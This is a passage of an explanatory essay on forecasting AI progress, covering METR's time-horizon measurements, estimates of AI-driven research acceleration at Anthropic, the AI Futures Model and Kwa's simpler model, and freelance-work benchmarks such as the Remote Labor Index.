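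Benchmark scores can't settle the matter, because they have accelerated before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. The change coincided with a shift towards reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and towards more reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore produce almost as large an acceleration as the one METR measured. METR's earlier period begins at about the time of the 2024 change, so Anthropic's doubling was probably a further acceleration. But METR warned that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would exaggerate the later increase.

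When METR made its assessment, AI mostly helped people do research rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet, entirely by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

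### How far the uplift is from tenfold

METR estimated the pace of progress, so comparing its estimate with a tenfold labour uplift requires a conversion. The table uses Greenblatt's rule for this, with his central weights, and assumes AI caused 80% of the increase in pace at every level. The first and last rows show the figures that would not have surprised METR.

| Pace of progress compared with before | Pace with AI's contribution alone | Implied labour uplift |
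|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.7 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.32 | 2.0 |
| 2 (METR's conclusion) | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 9.3 |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's labour uplift in October was probably around four, and even at a threefold pace it would be slightly below ten. The estimate of four is higher than Kwa's 2.5, but Kwa's figure was for the second quarter, before the newest internal models, and covered only help with coding.

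The conversion could be wrong in either direction. It ignores that new discoveries are getting harder, which is why Cotra thinks a doubled pace may already require an uplift of about ten. But if Anthropic also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments, as Tadepalli suspects, the uplift could be well below four.

Anthropic's employees gave a higher figure in informal polls on the company's messaging system in October, saying on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Under the same rule, a true labour uplift of twelve would by itself make progress 2.9 times as fast, close to the highest pace that would not have surprised METR. The employees may have overestimated their speed, or their figure may be right only for the tasks they had in mind, if AI helped much less with the rest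 of their work.

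## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

The benchmark index behind METR's assessment of Anthropic has arbitrary units, so it can show that progress has sped up but not when AI will be able to complete work that takes a person a month. METR's time horizon is measured in minutes and hours, which makes it easier to extrapolate. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that the AI Futures Project has called the underlying tasks "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Simulation models of automated research use the time horizon as an input, and expert panels have forecast it.

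### How METR measures a time horizon

METR gives the same tasks to people and to AI agents. The people are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times they took on successful attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each agent attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.

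METR next fits a logistic curve to each AI's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(T)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time T, α reflects the AI's ability, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β). If β is 0.6 and the 50% horizon is five hours, the curve gives a 35% chance of success on ten-hour tasks and an 80% chance on one-hour tasks.

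An AI with a five-hour horizon has an even chance of success, on average, on tasks that take people five hours, though its chance varies from task to task. Agents usually finish much faster than people. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest, which were the only ones where running it again would have helped.

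METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it up, so a thousand one-hour maths problems are still one-hour tasks. The people METR hires are new to each project, so an employee who already knew the code would probably need less time than METR's figure.

### Choosing a doubling time

If the horizon doubles at a constant rate, its length after time t is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon and d is the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and the end of 2026 is thirteen months later. The forecast for that date is 5 × 2^(13/7), or about 18 hours, if the doubling time is seven months, and 5 × 2^(13/4), or about 48 hours, if it is four months.

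METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. The last two columns below extrapolate each one from a time horizon of five hours in late November 2025.

| Trend | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of a 160-hour horizon (a working month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 20 hours | Mid-2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 41 hours | September 2027 |
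| Since 2024 | 89 days | 109 hours | February 2027 |

The choice of tasks also affects the result. With METR's previous set of tasks, the doubling time was 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty.

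Nguyen and Fithian also found that, for AI, tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore requires much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through this easier range between early 2023 and late 2024, which may make growth in that period look faster than it was. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

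Early in 2026 there was also a case for expecting a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post that put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, attributed the fast growth largely to reinforcement learning, which companies had expanded from a small base. They could no longer expand it as quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. A commenter added that the 80% horizons already seemed to be growing at their earlier, slower rate again.

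### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours.

Solving the formula for d gives a doubling time of 5.7 months for Cotra's median and 4.3 months, or 131 days, for the 80th percentile. Two weeks after the forecast, METR published the same 131-day figure for the trend since 2023. Cotra had therefore allowed only a 20% chance that growth would be faster than it had been over the previous three years.

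Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, and METR measured its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is hardly above the estimate for Opus 4.5. But in March, Cotra (2026) put more weight on the individual results in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had 19 software tasks that it thought would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Working from very precise specifications, agents had also written a C compiler and a web browser, which would have taken a person weeks or months.

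Cotra said the forecast, which started from the long-run trend and added a few hours for the possibility of faster growth, was much too conservative. With ten months left, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail at half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Even at the slowest rate in the table, 12 hours in February would grow to about 35 hours by then. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours, which would require doubling about every 3.3 months.

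### Why long horizons are hard to measure

To estimate the length of tasks a model can complete, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Opus 4.6 solved so many of the hardest tasks that few were left to set an upper limit. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's Joel Becker said adding or removing a single task might have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

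Longer tasks would help, but METR needs to know how long people take to complete them. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Lee calculates that paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs to take part.

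Errors in the human completion times have a limited effect on forecasts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number does not change their growth rate. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 moves the date of a milestone by about four months. An error that grows with task length would be an exception, and could arise if METR hired better programmers for its harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check whether this happened.

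On 20 November, METR published new measurements that included much longer tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The slowdown some expected has not appeared. A working week of 40 hours matches Cotra's 80th percentile from January but is well short of the 100 hours Cotra guessed in March.

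The update also included open-ended tasks that METR can't check automatically. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Such tasks are closer to the research taste that Greenblatt considers AI's main weakness, but they require expert judges, and a single number of hours does not describe the results well.

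### Whether growth is faster than exponential

An AI that could do any task a person can, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so doublings must become quicker at some point if AI is to reach that level. A co-author of METR's original 2025 paper, *Measuring AI ability to complete long tasks*, made this argument in a discussion of the paper, but said it had avoided forecasting quicker doublings as too speculative, since nobody knew whether each would be 10% or 20% quicker than the last.

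The difference is small at first and then becomes very large. Suppose the horizon is five hours and the next doubling takes four months. Reaching a working month takes five doublings, or 20 months at a constant rate. It takes about 16 months if each doubling is 10% quicker than the last, and about 13 if each is 20% quicker. But the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months at the 10% rate and after 20 months at the 20% rate.

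METR's 2025 paper found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March of that year much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested newer data in April 2026, using four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- a combined index of mathematics tests
- an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

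Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line when the logarithm of the horizon is plotted over time, and an upward curve means growth is faster than exponential. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data series, checked how well they predicted the next six months, and repeated this with progressively more data.

Every measure except WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, fit the data best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This suggests a single switch to a faster exponential trend, in which case forecasters should use a recent doubling time and keep it constant. But several steadily accelerating curves fit almost as well.

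WeirdML may differ because it allows a model only five attempts and no external tools, a setting that companies have not trained for. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

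Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects to the whole dispute because no scale marks equal steps in AI ability the way degrees Celsius mark equal steps in temperature. Exponential growth in task length therefore need not mean exponential growth in ability. The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is an example. The objection matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know when AI will complete month-long tasks, but they must still decide what such an AI could do.

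### Which horizon would mean automated coding

Estimates of the time horizon needed to automate coding or research vary widely. One commenter on *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* argued that AGI within a few years would be much more plausible if AI could do a smart intern's first month of work. In 2025, Greenblatt expected research engineering to be automated roughly two years after AI could reliably do month-long tasks.

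*METR Time Horizons* guessed that a six-month horizon would let AI companies do research about twice as fast. In October 2026, the best public models had horizons of only about a week, but Anthropic's models were probably already improving at twice their earlier pace. The company's unreleased models may have had longer horizons, but probably not six months, so AI seems to speed up research at a shorter horizon than the post guessed.

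Cotra doubts that time horizons of several weeks mean much, because a team can split most tasks of that length into shorter ones. A commenter raised a similar point about Greenblatt's large software projects. If so, AI that reliably did 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring a task by how long a large team would need, so that a task wouldn't count as long just because it involves a lot of work.

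The faster the horizon grows, the less the choice of threshold changes the forecast date. The horizon grows from one month to six in a little over nine months if it doubles every 3.6 months, and in a year and a half if it doubles every seven.

### How far software tasks stand for other work

METR says an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but expects horizons to differ by several factors of ten across all valuable work. Agents also do worse on messier tasks, and their scores drop considerably when METR judges the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

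*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's trend with data on real research tasks at OpenAI and Google. Naam had no METR measurements for the companies' models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, these estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, he estimated 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

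Part of the gap may come from tasks that no AI could complete as given, an objection Naam also discusses. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an AI would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the slope of 0.6 used earlier, this would cut its 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but would still leave most of a 33-fold gap unexplained.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if horizons on real research tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, they would reach a given length about a year and a half after METR's horizons do. Naam argues that this delay is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. But the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. With a slope of 0.6, that corresponds to the 50% horizon doubling about every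 four months, nearly as fast as METR's.

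## Simulation models of automated research

Extending a time horizon along its past trend assumes that nothing will change the speed of AI research, which won't hold if AI takes over part of the research that produces better AI. Simulation models are meant to represent this feedback. The most detailed is the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. Its forecast dates were several years later than the group's previous ones, mainly because the group had corrected its equations. During 2026 the group moved its forecasts earlier, mainly because AI improved faster than it had expected.

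### How the AI Futures Model works

The model simulates a loop at the leading AI company. Its central quantity is effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency.

1. The company trains an AI with a certain amount of effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines how much of the company's coding the AI can do.
3. Effective compute also determines the AI's research taste, which the model places on a scale of human researchers.
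4. People and AI write the code for experiments, and the company runs as many as its computing power allows. Research taste determines how much it learns from each. The result is the company's research effort.
5. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient, though each gain is harder to find than the last. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which returns the loop to its start.

Separate projections supply the growth of the company's computing power and human staff.

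Research taste matters most late in the process, when AI writes code almost instantly and computing power for experiments is the main limit. In Eli Lifland's settings, a top researcher learns about four times as much from an experiment as a median researcher, so an AI that improved from the median to the top level would learn about four times as much with the same computing power.

Hardly anyone has measured most of these quantities, so each forecaster gives a range for every parameter. A computer draws one value from each range, runs the loop and records when the AI reaches each milestone. It repeats this many times, and the median forecast for a milestone is the date by which the AI has reached it in half of the runs.

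The runs differ most in what happens once AI does all the research. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months. If each further doubling takes 30% less time than the last, research speed goes to infinity, or at least to its physical limit, within 20 months. If each takes 20% longer, progress keeps slowing unless the company adds computing power. With Lifland's settings of December 2025, the second case was the median result when only research taste improved, but doublings became quicker in 38% of the runs.

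### Why the dates first moved later

The AI Futures Project's previous model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive in two ways, one of which extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizon. Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and a doubling time of about 4.5 months. Lifland guessed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of ten years on tasks like METR's, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic guessed six weeks.

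The other method started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks with automatic scoring. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to outdo nearly all human attempts at these tasks in about 2026, and listed the gaps that would still separate it from a superhuman coder. For example, Lifland estimated that, at the 2024 rate of progress, AI would need 18 months to learn to handle longer tasks, 6 to work without ready-made tests and 3 to work with large codebases. AI would shorten these periods by speeding up research.

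Lifland's median was 2027 with the first method and 2028 with the second. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also used the second method and got 2032.

The first method depended heavily on a guess about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and an equal chance that doublings would stay the same length. Going from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings. If each takes 4.5 months, the horizon reaches ten working years in April 2031. If doublings shrink by 10% each time, it gets there in April 2028 and becomes infinite that December. The required horizon then matters little, because raising it from ten years to a thousand adds only four months. These dates leave out AI's contribution to research. When that was included, the model's median settings gave September 2028 for constant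 doublings and January 2027 for shrinking ones.

With Lifland's median settings, the AI Futures Model put the same milestone in December 2031, between three and five years later. The project traced the five-year difference to four changes:

- About two years came from expecting less help from AI before it could do all the coding. The old model had overlooked that discoveries get harder, so a lasting doubling of research effort would have doubled the growth of efficiency for ever.
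- Updated parameters, mostly for the time horizon, added about a year.
- Slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another.
- The last year came from counting computing power for experiments, which the old model had ignored.

A programming error had also inflated AI's early contribution. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the factor at the halfway point should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this moved the median of the RE-Bench method by about nine months.

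### From time horizons to coding uplift

In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both forecasters had previously estimated that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, but Kokotajlo shortened his estimate to 4 months and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Because of Claude Opus 4.6's performance, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder needed from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate.

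The time horizon requirement changed threefold because of one model, which shows how uncertain the right figure was. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder. The project now gave most weight to coding uplift, kept the time horizon as an alternative, and added a third method based on AI companies' revenue.

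An uplift of one means that AI makes no difference, so the project extrapolates the gain, which is the uplift minus one. Anthropic's staff reported coding uplifts of 1.25 and then 4 in surveys seven months apart, so the gain rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The later survey followed the release of Mythos, an unusually large step, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Staff probably exaggerate, but if they always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. Kokotajlo nevertheless chose a doubling time of five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

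Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026 and assumed that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The other rows below change one input at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at Automated Coder | Date |
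|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of METR's trial estimates) | 5 months | 20 | May 2029 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff survey) | 5 months | 20 | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 (the full model's figure) | September 2028 |

The dates span 20 months, whereas the two shapes of the time horizon trend gave dates three years apart. Uplift is harder to measure than a time horizon but easier to connect to the milestone.

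In the full model, the gain doubles faster as automation proceeds, which makes the date earlier. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo gave a median date of November 2027 for the Automated Coder, the project's Brendan Halstead gave January 2029, and Lifland gave January 2030. Lifland also gave a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

Kokotajlo was struck that the methods based on uplift, time horizon and revenue gave almost the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person chose the inputs for all three. The project said its forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but might have steered the results towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift calculation before he settled on his inputs for it.

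### The November 2026 forecast

Lifland and colleagues replaced these forecasts five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. They took from METR an estimate that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical pace. This matches METR's figure of 1.9 times for progress on benchmarks and its guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7.

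Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of such a pace by November was below 4%. Greenblatt's rule for converting productivity into progress roughly explains why. Kokotajlo's central inputs imply a coding uplift of 2.5 by November. If coding takes up half of researchers' time, that is a labour uplift of about 1.6, which makes overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. A 1.7-fold pace requires a labour uplift of 3.5, and AI would have to make coding 12 times as fast to achieve that through coding alone.

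Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping the model's equations and parameter ranges but discarding every run that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. They also made several simpler calculations, most of which assume that automation will not speed up progress any further.

| Method | What it extends | Superhuman AI Researcher |
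|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste, improving at the recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | How much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per benchmark point | The growing gain in research speed from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
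| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | During 2027, if software alone can sustain the acceleration |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Runs with a 1.7-fold AI-driven pace | February 2027 |

The research taste calculation is easy to reproduce in outline. The model treats the top researcher as the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. In Kokotajlo's settings, AI's taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. In the typical filtered run, AI had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. It then needs 3.1 ÷ 3, or about one year of 2025-style progress, which takes six months at twice that pace. Other inputs give other dates:

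| AI's taste in September 2026 | Improvement per year at the 2025 pace | Current pace | Top researcher's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 3 standard deviations | 2 | March 2027 |
| One standard deviation below | 3 | 2 | May 2027 |
| One standard deviation below | 2.3 (Lifland's August setting) | 2 | August 2027 |
| One standard deviation below | 2.3 | 1.4 (METR's figure with all developers' models) | December 2027 |
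| Median researcher | 0.5 | 2 | October 2029 |

Only the last row gives a date outside 2027, so the forecast can hold even if AI does not keep accelerating its own development. It does require the recent pace to continue and research taste to improve about as quickly as other abilities.

The filtered model is less well supported. If Kokotajlo's ranges produced 10,000 runs, fewer than 400 would have passed the filter, and those would have the most extreme combinations of parameters. When a result has such a low probability under a model, it may mean that some of the model's parameters were wrong, but it may also mean that the equations were. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required an AI-driven pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the remaining runs gave later dates, because AI's contribution grew more slowly in them than in most runs that met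 only the November condition.

Their final judgement was more cautious than February 2027. They thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive at some point in 2027, and they put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

### Kwa's simpler model

Thomas Kwa studied the AI Futures Model in detail, counted 33 parameters and built a version with 8. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, describes the result. Its two equations are:

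growth of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × S))^v)

S is the efficiency of algorithms, C is computing power, L is the number of human researchers and f is the share of AI research that AI has automated. E is the effective compute at which that share reaches half, and v measures how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The exponents α and ζ are the weights on labour and computing power, and β represents how discoveries become harder to make.

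People work only on the tasks AI can't do. When AI has automated half of the research, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and when it has automated 99%, each gets a hundred times as many. The automated share of research approaches 100% but never reaches it.

Kwa assumed that each year algorithms were becoming five times as efficient and computing power was growing 2.6-fold, and that AI had automated between 25% and 50% of research by January 2026. The median date for 99% automation was late 2032.

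A simpler calculation, which assumes constant growth, helps explain this result. The two growth rates together multiply effective compute by 13 each year. With v in the middle of Kwa's range, going from 40% to 99% automation requires about 1.5 million times as much effective compute, which would take five and a half years, until mid-2031. The two ends of the range for v give the end of 2028 and early 2034. Kwa's median is later than mid-2031 mainly because the model slows the growth of staff and computing power from around 2030 and makes discoveries harder, which together outweigh the help from automation.

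In February, Kwa's date was close to Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, which was then early 2032, so most of the gap between Kwa's date and the November forecasts comes from newer evidence. METR's assessment suggests a labour uplift of about four in October 2026, which in Kwa's model means AI had automated 75% of research. The shortcut doesn't reach 75% until September 2027. Starting from 75% in October 2026 moves 99% automation to September 2030, and doubling the pace as well moves it to September 2028.

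The rest of the gap comes from Kwa's deliberately conservative assumptions. Kwa leaves out superhuman research taste, which in the AI Futures Model lets a company learn far more from the same experiments. The two models also differ on the last few tasks. In the AI Futures Model, the share of coding that AI can do approaches 105%, so it passes 100% at some level of ability. The project argues that a ceiling of exactly 100% would always leave some important coding that people do better, which it finds unrealistic. Kwa calls the 105% figure somewhat arbitrary.

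Kwa chose a formula that lets additional computing power make up for missing labour without limit, which makes the date earlier. When Kwa asked why the AI Futures Model did not do the same, Lifland answered that infinite computing power would then bring infinite progress even with a fixed staff. Kwa did not find this very implausible, and noted that the ratio of labour to computing power changes too little over the period to affect the dates much.

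Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and called its inputs educated guesses. The model can hardly be tested on earlier years because AI automated very little research before 2025. Kwa still concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody slows it down. Kwa's model gives a later date only if automation and discoveries are both near the difficult end of their ranges.

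### Objections to the dates

Kwa's main complaint about the AI Futures Model was that a single parameter, which sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo had found a smaller but still large effect in December 2025. Assuming constant doublings moved the date five years later, to 2034, although a doubling time of four months brought it back to 2030. The switch to coding uplift was largely a response to this problem.

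In a disclaimer added to the 2025 forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that it relied substantially on intuition because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively. The project argues that a model makes its guesses visible, and anyone can enter different ones on its website. That helps readers find the source of a disagreement, but it doesn't make the resulting dates more reliable.

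Research taste is now the most important input, and it can now be partly measured. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. The AI models designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate, fixed coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill would not affect the score. A participant who matches an expert's result with half the computing power is counted as having twice the taste. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3 times the best expert attempt (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

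On this measure, the leading AI models' research taste has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The simulation model's fourfold gap between a median and a top researcher is two doublings, so at that rate AI would cross it in six months, as in the first row of the research taste table. But the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, and the acceleration disappears when Sherburn measures the quality of the final results instead of the computing power saved. TasteVal also supplies the problem and a way to score the answer, so it does not test how well AI chooses which problems to work on.

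ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, separates easily checked from hard-to-check research taste in a variant of the November model. An idea first has to work in a small experiment. The gain must then carry over to a large training run, and the better score must finally reflect something of real value. Companies can check the second step and train AI to predict it. Whether a score reflects real value is hard to check, so ronbodkin assumes that AI's judgement of it improves by only half a standard deviation per year of progress, not three. This moves Top-Expert-Dominating AI from June 2027 to February 2029. The half is also a guess, but the change shows that 20 months of the forecast can depend on one number that nobody has measured.

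The dates also depend largely on one heavily redacted report, METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz asked whether forecasters should be so sensitive to the exact points on one benchmark graph, since small changes in an accelerating trend can greatly shift the forecast dates. In *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the graph and found that its points also fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before.

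In the research taste calculation, replacing a pace of 2 with 1.63 delays the result by only about six weeks if AI starts at the level of a median researcher. The filtered model's result could change more, because it depends on both the pace and AI's share of the acceleration. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the AI-driven pace was below 1.5, and the filter would have kept many more ordinary runs.

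The simple calculations are also not independent of each other. They draw on METR's estimate, Anthropic's benchmark scores or what Anthropic's staff report, so an error in one company's data could affect several of them. Cotra, whose extrapolation reached superintelligence within a year, also started from the public version of METR's report. Greenblatt helped with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave comments.

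Davidson considers the report strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. The evidence for automation is strong because AI is both better at AI research and improving faster than Davidson had realised. Davidson argues that if AI did not cause the recent speed-up, the explanation is that progress had become easier to make. That would also strengthen the feedback loop, since the same research effort would bring a larger gain.

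## Tests of AI on real remote work

Several groups have tested AI directly on remote work such as editing videos, drawing floor plans and preparing tax returns. Their results are the closest evidence there is on whether AI can serve as a drop-in remote worker. Simulations of AI research don't test whether the resulting AI could also do such tasks.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is a set of 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe buying past work from experienced professionals. Each project includes a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and what the professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, including architecture, 3D models, video, audio and data analysis.

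Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. Most were cheap, and together they made up 1.2% of the total value. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 2.1% and GPT-5 reached 1.7%. Graders found poor quality in 46% of AI deliveries, missing parts in 36% and damaged or unusable files in 18%. One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. In some architectural projects, the house looked different from one view to the next. AI did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports and programming interactive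 charts.

The best score has since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the July 2026 results, and Scale Labs, which runs the human grading, lists the scores from October. The November score is from Vonk's *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (2026).

| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
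| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Part of the increase up to July came from better working conditions. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, agents originally had at most $30 to spend on each project. In July they had $50, or $150 in the case of Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs. A second AI also inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. An employer could arrange the same, so the higher scores are relevant to a forecast of remote work. But $150 is not far below the median price of a project, so AI might save little on cheaper projects or even cost more than the freelancer.

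*The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) notes that the best score has doubled about every three months, but warns against extending that trend. One more doubling would bring the score to 83%, and the next would take it past 100%. The ratio of successes to failures, which has no upper limit, rose about 27-fold in a little over a year. At that rate, the score would reach 90% in late summer 2027, or later if the remaining projects are harder than those AI has already completed.

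Even a score of 100% would not mean that AI could do all remote work, because the index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client, working in a team or waiting a long time for results. It also contains only projects that a professional finished successfully, so it doesn't show how often a newly hired freelancer would fail.

### Professional tasks and computer use

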